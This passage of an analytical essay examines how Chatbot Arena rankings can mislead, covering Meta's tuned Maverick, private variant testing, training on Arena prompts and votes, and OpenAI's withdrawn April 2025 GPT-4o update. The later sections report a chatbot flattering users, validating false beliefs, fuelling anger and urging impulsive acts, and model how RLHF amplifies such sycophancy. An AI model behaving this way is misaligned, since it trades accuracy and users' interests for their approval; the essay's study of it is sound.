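The score of 1417 was a real measurement of the tuned version. Voters who didn't know which model they were reading chose its answers often enough to put it second. But people could only download a different version, so it was a mistake to treat the score as information about that model.

Meta did not release the tuned version or explain how to reproduce it. This weakens the defence that, because developers often customise open models, the tuned version usefully showed what Maverick could become. Lambert called Meta's failure to release it "a major slight" to the people who build on its models. A developer who chose Maverick because of the score would have had to recreate Meta's tuning from scratch.

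Meta could have fixed the mismatch by releasing the tuned version, but users would then have received its long, emoji-filled answers. Arena later required the tested and released models to be identical. This rule ensures that a score describes a product people can use, though the features that won votes may still not be good for them.

The mismatch is also a separate issue from testing many versions and publishing the best result, although Meta tested 27 private variants before the launch. If a developer tests ten equally good versions, random error will put one of them on top, and its score would tend to fall in a fresh round of votes. The tuned Maverick's advantage didn't depend on luck, because voters liked its style, and Meta would have benefited from it even with a single entry. If a developer instead released the exact version that got the luckiest of ten scores, the tested and released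 models would match, but the score would still be too high.

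## Testing many private variants and publishing one

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published in late April 2025, about three weeks after the Llama 4 launch, revealed that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena. A private variant is an unreleased version of a model that a developer enters under a code name. Visitors vote on its answers as usual, but its score stays off the public leaderboard. The developer can test several variants at once and release the one that scores best. Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and eleven co-authors argued that this let a few large companies climb the ranking by disclosing only their best scores.

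### A complaint from a competitor

Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs. The other five came from universities and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Cohere is an AI developer whose models compete on Arena, and the paper discloses that the company had been submitting them since March 2024. In November 2024 the researchers asked Arena's organisers why one of these models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in so few battles. During those talks they learned that some developers were testing several variants in private.

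Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, called the result "quite a salty paper". Its conclusion describes the large developers' conduct as "undoubtedly a new low for the AI research field". Cohere's stake is a good reason to be sceptical of the paper's interpretations, but it matters less for the counts of private variants, because the paper lists every code name and gives examples of the models' descriptions of themselves.

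### Asking the models who made them

Arena's public data leaves out private battles, so the researchers collected their own. Between January and March 2025, their program opened about 150 battles a day on the site, 5,864 in all. In each battle, it first asked both models "Who are you?", sometimes adding that they should give only their name and who trained them. Then it asked a question so easy that both answers should be equally good, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The program saved the models' code names with their replies. These battles shouldn't have affected the ranking, since Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity.

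If a model consistently named one company, the researchers assigned it to that company. They found these private variants on the main text leaderboard:

| Developer | Private variants, January to March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | 27 |
| Google | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Nvidia | 2 |
| Alibaba, Reka, StepFun, xAI | 1 each |

Cohere's four private variants were part of the researchers' own experiments, and the company had never tested privately before. Meta had another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for questions about images, which brought its total to 43. The researchers found no private variants from university labs.

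Chatbots can be wrong about who made them. Several of Arena's own experimental entries, which passed prompts on to other companies' models, identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them. Still, the count of 27 Meta variants looks solid. Twenty of them named Meta or its Llama models in at least eight replies each, and the other seven, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7", did so in one to four replies each. LMArena's point-by-point rebuttal, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, does not dispute the number.

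The counts may be too low, because the researchers couldn't identify the makers of another 14 models, including "kiwi", "pineapple" and "prancer". Comparisons between companies are less reliable, because the three months included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta had a lot to test. A company planning a summer launch would have appeared to test little. The paper also places all of Meta's variants in March, but its tables record two of them in February battles.

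The researchers suspected that the practice was older. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it with another version on the 21st. The researchers thought one company was unlikely to reach the top twice in a week unless it was testing several versions at once. Their inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since a company that finished two versions a week apart would produce the same pattern.

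### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters 50 identical copies of a model, each of which would win half its battles in the long run. After 3,000 battles each, the copies should average about 1,500 wins, but some will have more by chance. On average, the luckiest of the 50 will have about 1,562 wins, or 52.1%. If the developer publishes only that copy's score, the model will look about 14 Arena points stronger than it is.

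Each score, taken alone, is as likely to be too high as too low. The published score is biased upward because the developer chooses it after seeing them all, and the highest score is usually one that came out too high by chance.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a short proof. Let F(x) be the probability that a single score is x or lower. For the best of N independent scores to be x or lower, all N must be, and the probability of that is F(x) multiplied by itself N times. This is smaller than F(x) unless F(x) is 0 or 1, so the best score tends to be higher than a typical one. The average difference is

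$$E[\text{best of } N] - E[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right)dx$$

This is greater than zero whenever there are at least two scores and they vary at all.

If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average gain equals the standard error times a multiplier that depends only on N. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error is about 6.3 Arena points, which gives these gains:

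| Identical copies tested | Multiplier | Average gain of the best copy (Arena points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 |

The first ten copies provide most of the gain, and going from 27 to 50 adds less than two points. The researchers used a common approximation for the multiplier, √(2 ln N), which is somewhat too high for these numbers of copies and gives 17.7 points for 50. LMArena's own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave about 11 points, so the two sides roughly agree about the effect of luck alone.

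LMArena calls such boosts "minimal", but 11 points separated third place from tenth in November 2026.

### How quickly new votes remove the luck

LMArena also replied that the advantage from a lucky test score fades, because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release and a variant that was lucky in testing is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform's technical note on the paper's simulation, concludes that even a short period of continued testing makes the bias negligible.

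The bias shrinks as new votes come in, but how quickly depends on whether the score still includes the test votes. If it does, the score is roughly an average of the old and new results, weighted by the number of votes. A 14-point gain from 3,000 test votes would fall to 7 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 points after 27,000 new votes. By then the standard error would be about 2 points, so the remaining bias would hardly matter. If Arena instead scored the released model only on votes cast after the developer had chosen it, the bias would disappear immediately, although the score would be less precise at first.

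Early scores matter because developers advertise them at launch, as Meta did with Maverick. At the time of the dispute, LMArena announced a privately tested model's score once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. LMArena planned to mark such scores as "provisional" until 2,000 more votes came in after release, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel.

This plan would have only partly solved the problem. If a model's 2,000 test votes still counted toward its score, half of the points it gained by luck would remain when the label came off. A developer that tested exactly ten variants would avoid the label, even though the best of ten identical copies with 2,000 votes each gains about 12 points on average by luck.

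### When the variants really differ

Developers have little reason to test identical copies. They usually test versions with different training data or settings, and voters may really like some of them more than others. Suppose the variants' true Arena strengths have a standard deviation of s points. Their measured scores then have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s^2 + 6.3^2}$$

and the best score exceeds the average by this amount times the same multiplier as before. Luck's share of the gain equals its share of the variance, 6.3²/(s² + 6.3²).

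The researchers couldn't see the scores of other companies' private variants, so s is unknown. The table shows what happens with 27 variants, 3,000 votes each and several assumed values of s. All figures are in Arena points.

| Standard deviation of true strength | Average gain of the winner | Part due to luck | Part due to real differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 23.7 | 6.8 | 16.9 |
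| 25 | 51.5 | 3.1 | 48.4 |
| 50 | 100.7 | 1.6 | 99.1 |

If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of 25 points, the winner scores about 52 points above the average variant, and only about 3 of those points are luck that new votes would remove. Voters would choose the winner over an average variant in about 57% of battles. Luck matters less when the variants differ more, because a lucky but ordinary variant is less likely to overtake the strongest ones.

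The gain therefore depends mostly on how much the variants are assumed to differ. *The Leaderboard Illusion* assumes a standard deviation of 20 points in an appendix and gets a gain of about 56 points for 50 variants. With the exact multiplier, the gain is about 47 points.

The paper's main simulation also used variants that differ, and the paper reports two results for it. The summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Testing more variants can't lower the expected best score, so the two figures can't both come from the same simulation. By the multipliers above, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 points from 20 variants would require about 27.

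*Feedback on Figure 7* criticised an earlier version of the paper, which reported a gain of 100 points after 20 variants, because the researchers had drawn numbers from bell curves centred on 1200, so their choice of spread determined the result. The revised paper describes simulating individual battles and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to them, apparently in response, and the 100-point figure in its summary is probably left over from an earlier draft. Simulating battles is more realistic, but the researchers still have to choose how much the variants differ.

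The researchers later presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The conference abstract still gives the count of 27 variants but no longer names Meta. Neither the abstract nor the slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues give a figure for the simulated gain. It seems best to disregard the 100-point figure.

The technical note's more important objection is that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, the real differences are "not a problem", because helping developers select their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. This is statistically right. The paper calls the whole gain "bias", but if a variant is truly 48 points stronger with Arena's voters, a score that reflects this is accurate.

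Selection can still mislead people who use the ranking to compare companies. In another simulation, the researchers compared two families of models. Family A was weaker on average, but its developer tested many variants and published the best, while Family B's developer entered only one. Family A ranked higher. That ranking correctly showed which of the two published models voters preferred, but a reader would be wrong to conclude from it that Family A's developer generally builds better models.

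### Two tests with Cohere's own models

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that answers questions about images, without telling Arena they were the same. They used only two to avoid taking up too much of the voters' time. They also compared two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on some of Cohere's internal tests.

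| Models | Lower Arena score | Higher Arena score | Gap | Other models in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, different variants | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena complained that the researchers had left out the confidence intervals, which the revised paper includes. LMArena also pointed out that the intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point difference between them is within the expected noise. The arithmetic supports this, since intervals of that width correspond to roughly 1,000 votes per copy, and two identical copies with that many votes should differ by about 12 points on average.

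In the researchers' test, two copies of the same model scored 1069 and 1052. A developer could publish only the higher score and pass four competitors without changing the model. The test illustrates this advantage, but two copies are far too few to measure its average size.

The 38-point gap between the 32B variants is harder to attribute to noise, because the 95% margin for the difference is about 34 points if the errors are independent. But the paper says it shows "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models". If this means that the researchers picked the readings furthest apart, they exaggerated the gap through the same kind of selection they were criticising. The test makes it plausible that two candidates with similar internal results can differ noticeably on Arena, but it can't establish that 25 points, or any other number, is the usual spread.

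### Was private testing open to everyone?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing of many variants as an "unstated policy" that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the platform had room for. It said larger companies submit more because they develop more models. It added that it had helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as xAI or OpenAI.

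Both sides are partly right. LMArena had a policy on unreleased models, so private testing was not a secret. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not. Cohere learned about the practice only by asking why its model appeared so rarely. Its nine tests show that a company could take part once it knew about the practice, but they don't show how many other developers knew.

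University labs may be absent from the counts because they didn't know they could test several variants, or because they didn't have several to test. Even if the policy were well advertised, a company that can afford to train 27 candidates would benefit far more than a lab with one.

In its first public response, quoted by Willison, LMArena said its policy prevented developers from "just reporting the highest score they received during testing", because LMArena published a score only for the model they released. If properly enforced, this rule prevents a repeat of the Maverick mismatch, but a developer can still release whichever variant scored highest.

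### Is the voters' favourite better for users?

The remaining dispute is whether the variant that Arena's voters like best is also better for users generally. LMArena assumes it is when it says any non-trivial gain "has to come from substantial model improvements". The tuned Maverick, with its padded answers, is a counterexample.

The researchers point out that a developer typically finishes with several candidates of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. The developer has to weigh results from many tests to choose one, and a clear lead on Arena can determine the choice. Suppose one candidate handles long documents more reliably and another writes livelier replies to short questions. Arena's voters mostly ask short questions, so they would probably prefer the livelier one. If the developer released that one, people who work with long documents would get the worse model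 for their purposes.

How much users gain when a developer releases the Arena winner from many variants depends on the voters' judgement. Suppose each variant's usefulness to the general public could be measured, and let r be the correlation between usefulness and true Arena strength among the variants. Assume that both are normally distributed, that true strength has a standard deviation of 25 Arena points, and that 27 variants receive 3,000 votes each. Releasing the winner instead of a random variant then raises usefulness by about 1.9r standard deviations on average. If r is 0.5, users gain almost a full standard deviation. If r is 0, they gain nothing, although the published score is still about 52 points higher. If r is negative, they are worse off on average.

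I expect r to be lower among a developer's final candidates for a single release than among models in general. The candidates are much more alike in ability, so tone, length and formatting may account for more of the difference in their votes. A strong match between Arena's full ranking and other tests wouldn't show what r is for these candidates, because the full ranking includes hundreds of models of very different ability, and almost any sensible test can separate the weakest from the strongest.

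It could still be well above zero. Voters notice some mistakes and misunderstandings, so a candidate that makes fewer should win more votes. Developers also have to choose somehow, and thousands of votes from strangers may be a better guide than a fixed test whose questions have leaked into the training data. The best evidence would be the Arena scores of all the candidates for a release and measurements of how well each helped people outside Arena. The researchers had no access to the Arena scores, and LMArena's reply does not include them.

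Records of which models people pay to use might help. Willison relays AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's proposal to look at OpenRouter's rankings, which are based on how much text its customers process with each model. These customers can switch models easily, and Karpathy argued that they have good reason to choose well. At the end of April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was first on OpenRouter's monthly list but 20th on Arena. This doesn't prove that Arena's voters were wrong, because building software with a model differs from chatting with it, and Karpathy said that customers also weigh cost. Willison also notes that a single large customer could move OpenRouter's ranking by switching models.

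### What publishing the other scores would change

Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first responses didn't address what he saw as the main problem. If companies can submit dozens of variants and publish only the best score, he argued, Arena is "very actively incentivizing models to game the system". I think this objection holds despite the statistical rebuttal. In the example with 27 variants, new votes remove only 3 of the winner's 52 points, and the developer keeps the other 49 whether or not they correspond to anything useful. Since the failed variants' scores stay private, trying more of them doesn't hurt the developer's reputation.

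He wanted a footnote beside each leading model to say how many variants its developer had tested and how the others had scored. Suppose companies A and B each publish a model that scores 1500. Without the footnote, the two models look the same. But company A's other variants scored between 1480 and 1498, while company B's scored between 1400 and 1450. Company A seems to have a model that voters like however it tunes the details. Company B may have found a real improvement or just a style that suits Arena's voters, so a careful buyer would want to know more before trusting its score.

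*The Leaderboard Illusion* made five recommendations to Arena:

1. Publish the score of every model tested, including private variants, and never let a developer withdraw one.
2. Set a public limit on the number of private variants per developer, for example three at a time.
3. Retire closed and open models at equal rates, for example the lowest-scoring 30% of each group.
4. Choose which models to show according to how uncertain their scores are, as Arena's founders originally proposed.
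5. Publish a full list of the models that Arena has retired.

The first two deal with selective disclosure. Publishing every score would give readers the information Willison asked for, though a developer could still release the winner. Limiting the number of variants would reduce the gain itself. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the best of three variants scores about 22 points above average, compared with 52 for the best of 27. The limit would have to cover the whole period before a launch, because a developer allowed three variants at a time could still test 27 in nine rounds. The paper's fuller discussion does propose a limit for each model launch.

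A company that had to publish the score of every failed experiment might submit fewer models or none. The researchers don't estimate how many companies would leave, but they accept that developers have valid reasons to test models anonymously before release. Willison notes that Arena's regular users also enjoy trying these models early.

In its reply, LMArena promised clearer rules and the provisional label, but it did not agree to a fixed limit or to publishing every variant's score. It said it had always published results only for publicly available models. LMArena, now called Arena, still has the reply on its website, including the estimate of 11 points.

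## Training on the leaderboard's own prompts and votes

Private testing also gives developers data. When Arena picks a model for a battle, it sends the user's prompt to whichever company runs that model. OpenAI, Google and other makers of closed models host their own models, so they receive every prompt their models answer. They can keep these prompts and use them to train the next model they enter.

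Arena keeps the votes. A developer that sees only its own traffic knows what people asked and what its model replied, but not what the opponent wrote or which answer won. A redesign in May 2025 gave developers a little of this information. LMArena (2025) explained that when a visitor votes and then asks a follow-up question, a new pair of models receives the previous winning answer as part of the conversation. Their developers can therefore often see an answer that has just won, though not the one it beat.

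### Who receives the prompts

A developer with more models on Arena receives more prompts. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one private variant and 19.4% with three. Meta had 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch.

The amount also depends on each model's sampling rate, the percentage of a day's battles in which it appears. The researchers estimated these rates from the battles they had opened to identify private variants. The table gives the highest daily rate they recorded for any model from each of seven developers between January and March 2025.

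| Developer | Model | Battles with the model | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private variant) | 52 of 152 | 34.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34.0% |
| xAI | anonymous-test (private variant) | 22 of 100 | 22.0% |
| Meta | gaia (private variant) | 27 of 151 | 17.9% |
| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear (private variant) | 18 of 165 | 10.9% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Tulu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
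| Reka | margherita-plain (private variant) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

The samples are small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 44% for OpenAI (34 of 100 battles) and from about 1% to 8% for Reka (5 of 151). Using each company's highest measured rate also inflates the figures more for companies with many models, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. But luck can't plausibly explain the tenfold difference between OpenAI and Reka.

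LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy using them. It also gave new models extra battles, and GPT-4.5 was a day old when the researchers recorded its 34%. However, Reka's entry was also unreleased and got no obvious boost. If Arena had drawn 60 models equally often, each would have appeared in 3.3% of battles.

Because the calculation corrects for uneven sampling, a high rate doesn't raise a model's score, but it does bring the developer more prompts.

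The researchers estimated each developer's share of all the data by counting the battles its models appeared in. OpenAI's share was 20.4% and Google's was 19.2%. With about 3 million votes and two models per battle, each company's models would have answered roughly a million prompts or more. Together, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%.

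LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models at only 8.8% because they left out open-weight models such as Llama. It said the correct figure was 40.9%. This was a fair criticism of any claim about open models as a whole, but the revised paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides now nearly agree.

The developers of open models probably received less than that share. If another company hosted a model, the prompts went to the host. The developer could use whatever Arena published, or ask Arena for up to 20% of the data involving its own models. If outside companies had hosted all 83 open-weight models, and every developer had asked, the developers would have received about 6% of the data instead of 29.7%.

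### Retired models and weaker links

Once Arena retires a model, its developer stops receiving prompts through it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* claims that Arena silently retired 205 of its 243 public models, cutting how often it showed them to nearly zero without telling their developers. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired.

The 205 are the models that averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The count seems to include models that Arena officially retired. The paper's percentages for closed, open-weight and open-source models imply that about 167 were retired without an announcement and the rest officially. By the same percentages, 80% of closed models and 88 to 89% of open ones had been retired, so open models were only slightly more likely to be retired overall, but much more likely to be retired without an announcement.

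Retirement can also make the ranking less reliable. Suppose an old model and a new one never meet, but both fight a third model, which links them. The old model fought the linking model 2,500 times, and all three are about equally strong. The margin of error for the gap between old and new then depends on how long the linking model stays:

| Battles between the linking model and the new one | 95% margin for the gap between old and new |
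|---|---|
| 2,500 | ±19 Arena points |
| 100 | ±69 Arena points |
| 0 | no limit |

Real models share many opponents, so Arena can retire one of those opponents without much harm. The researchers simulated a ranking with too few links between models and got the wrong order, but they didn't show that Arena's own network had become disconnected.

A change in what users ask can cause errors even when the links hold. In another simulation, model B beat model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but only 20% on a second kind. Most early battles used the first task and most later ones used the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, B kept its early wins and avoided the later losses, so it ranked too high and D too low. The researchers invented these win rates, so the simulation shows only that the problem is possible. But Arena's prompts do change. Russian prompts grew from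 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but left early would have received few Russian prompts.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used real votes to test how much a ranking depends on which models it includes. They took about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and, for each one, looked for the family of models whose removal would change its rank the most. Removing that family moved the model by one to four places. This is only a rough guide to the effect of retiring models, because they deleted the family's past battles, whereas Arena keeps them.

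### How far old prompts predict new ones

Arena's main defence against training on the test is that users keep asking new questions. The Cohere researchers checked this with 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. About 20% of the prompts were duplicates. January's conversations repeated 7.3% of December's prompts word for word, or 9% including near-copies.

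Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* gives a similar figure from 355,575 battles in 2024. Roughly 75% of each day's prompts differed significantly from any prompt on an earlier day, and the repeats were mostly greetings. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) had already noted that many first-time users typed "hello", and described a step to remove prompts repeated too often.

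Memorising answers to old prompts would therefore win few battles. A developer can learn more from the overall mix of requests, such as which languages are becoming more common and how much detail people ask for. Recent prompts are the most useful for this, and the companies with the most traffic receive the most of them.

### The fine-tuning experiment

To measure how much Arena data could help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere's Command family, meaning they trained the existing model further on examples of prompts and answers. They made three versions, each trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 166,000 examples.

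The versions had the same fixed budget and differed only in where their examples came from. Arena battles supplied none of the examples for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, mathematics, code and several languages.

The researchers tested the results on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena's users. Arena's team selected them for qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge or problem-solving. As on AlpacaEval, an AI judge, rather than human voters, compares the tested model's answers with a reference model's. In this experiment, the reference was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

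They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper's abstract reports as a 112% gain. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. The first 30% of Arena data provided most of the gain. The researchers hadn't tuned the training settings. They estimated that large companies might have 5 to 10 times as much Arena data as the experiment used.

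MMLU scores barely changed, so the researchers concluded that the gains were specific to Arena-style prompts. One exam isn't enough to establish that, because a model can become much better at explaining a contract or fixing a program without answering more multiple-choice questions correctly.

### What survives Arena's objections

LMArena's main objection, which is correct, was that the experiment doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes. The researchers defended their choice of test by pointing out that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank very different models correctly and still exaggerate the effect of one kind of training.

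Answer length could be one reason for the 26-point gain. On AlpacaEval, a single sentence asking for shorter or longer answers could move a model's raw win rate by more than that. If Arena examples taught the Cohere model to write longer answers with more formatting, that alone might account for much of the gain. The researchers report neither answer length nor a win rate adjusted for style.

It is also unclear how much the prompts contributed. The paper describes the Arena examples only as samples from battles and doesn't identify the models that wrote the answers. If stronger models wrote many of them, the Cohere model may have improved by imitating those answers, and a developer with only a log of users' prompts would need another source of good answers.

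The experiment shows that training on Arena data is an easy way for a developer to greatly improve its results with an AI judge on Arena-style prompts. Some of the gain would plausibly carry over to live votes. The researchers could have checked this by entering the three versions on Arena as private variants, as they did with other Cohere models. They thought developers were probably already using Arena data to gain an advantage, but had no direct evidence.

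### Learning what users ask and learning what wins

Training on Arena data isn't necessarily gaming. Suppose a developer's logs show that many people paste in a broken spreadsheet formula and ask what is wrong. If the developer trains its model to find such errors, the model wins more battles and these users get better help. Now suppose the votes show that replies win more often when they open with a compliment. Training the model to open with compliments also wins battles, but it doesn't help users fix their formulas.

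A model mostly learns the first kind of lesson from prompts, as long as Arena's users want the same things as everyone else, but in some ways they don't. Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out most long documents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. A developer that copied this mix of prompts might neglect people who use AI for long reports or medieval literature.

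Movva and colleagues trained a model on Arena's votes after reversing the votes against appropriate refusals. This improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a test of models that score answers, without reducing overall performance. Training on the original votes had therefore taught a preference for unsafe answers without improving general quality.

Votes also let a developer predict future wins. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) describes a model trained on Arena votes that takes a prompt and estimates which of two AI models will win on it. On 41,507 battles kept out of training, its predictions were better than those based on the models' overall scores, and they improved with more training data. Arena later applied a related idea in AutoEval, which scores models with a predictor trained on votes. A developer with enough votes could build its own predictor and compare many versions of a model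 before entering any of them. It could use these comparisons to find real weaknesses or, equally well, to find a style that voters like.

The ArenaHard experiment mixed the two kinds of learning. A better design would train one model on Arena prompts with expert-checked answers, and another on the same prompts with the winning answers. If only the second model did better on Arena, and the first was more helpful elsewhere, the second model's extra votes would be a poor guide to usefulness.

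### What Arena shares and publishes

Arena has shared data with developers openly since at least March 2024, and its policies say the purpose is to help them improve their models. Developers who train on it are therefore using it as intended. The terms have changed over time:

| Policy | What developers receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Data that includes their own model's answers | Periodic releases that later include the developers' data |
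| Mid-2025 | The same on request, with up to 20% of the votes on an unreleased model | All votes behind the public ranking from 1 July 2025, and some conversations |
| October 2026 | Conversation data from tests of unreleased models | "A fraction of the data" |

The first row comes from LMSYS (2024) and the second from LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*. The 2025 promise would have let anyone recalculate the ranking, but without access to every conversation. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, contains neither that promise nor the 20% limit.

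The current policy addresses some of the complaints about access. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models and says that a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with some adjustments. At least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Unreleased models could still take part in up to 80%, and Arena may share the conversation from each of those battles with the developer.

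Smaller developers can train on the data Arena publishes. By April 2025 it had released 1.5 million prompts for research, according to LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025). In July 2025 it added about 140,000 conversations, each with both models' answers, the vote and labels for the type of request. Arena has since published the full history of its rankings, which shows how scores changed but doesn't include the conversations needed to train a model.

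The July 2025 release, which covers 53 models and ends that month, was still the latest set of votes available for *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, published in September 2026. A company testing an unreleased model that September could get conversations from its own test, with current users and rival models.

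## Flattery and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also train a model on their own customers' approval. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it was too sycophantic. Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. A sycophantic chatbot may praise a hopeless business plan, or tell someone who has let a friend down that they did nothing wrong.

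### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI explained the update in a short notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and in a longer review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

To update a ChatGPT model, OpenAI has it write answers to many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked good alone, including fresher data and changes to memory. It also added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

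OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Neither account reports an experiment that separates the thumbs signal from the other changes, so how much it contributed is uncertain. It is also unclear how new the signal was, because the notice of 29 April describes thumbs feedback as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, while the later review calls it an addition.

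The update did well in most of OpenAI's checks before release. It scored well on offline evaluations, which are fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the small number of ChatGPT users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the A/B test was a weak check for flattery, because it measured users' approval, including thumbs-up clicks, and training had already rewarded the model for earning those clicks.

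Experienced staff also chat with each new model before launch. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and had no pre-release test that measured it. It had to decide whether a few experts' doubts should hold back an update that users liked. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

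OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

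OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, because it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### OpenAI's users, not Arena's voters

OpenAI was directly optimizing for feedback from its own users, and neither account mentions Arena's ranking. On 27 March 2025, Willison noted that the chat version of GPT-4o announced that day had just reached second place on Arena, behind only Gemini 2.5. Meta's tuned Maverick overtook it in early April. OpenAI had advertised the March version as using fewer emojis, so the company wasn't simply making every part of the model's style more cheerful.

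That rank is for the March version, so it can't show how Arena's voters would have received the April update. The episode matters for Arena because a thumbs-up and a vote in a battle both record what someone likes just after reading an answer. OpenAI's A/B tests also include side-by-side comparisons like Arena's. If this kind of approval misled OpenAI about its own product, it could mislead Arena too.

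### From approval to sycophancy

Suppose a user writes that antibiotics will cure their cold and asks how many days to take them. One answer explains that antibiotics don't work on colds, and another suggests five days. A user who knew some medicine would prefer the first answer, but some users who don't will vote for the second because it agrees with what they already believe.

People can't judge every answer a chatbot writes during training, so developers train a second AI model, called a reward model, to predict from past votes which answers people prefer. The chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

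Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when these steps make a model more sycophantic. Their analysis covers reward models that use the same Bradley-Terry formula as Arena's ranking. If voters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

Training then makes each answer y more or less likely according to its reward r(y):

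$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here π is the probability that the model gives the answer, and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. For a model that starts by agreeing with a false belief 20% of the time, the result is:

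| β | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

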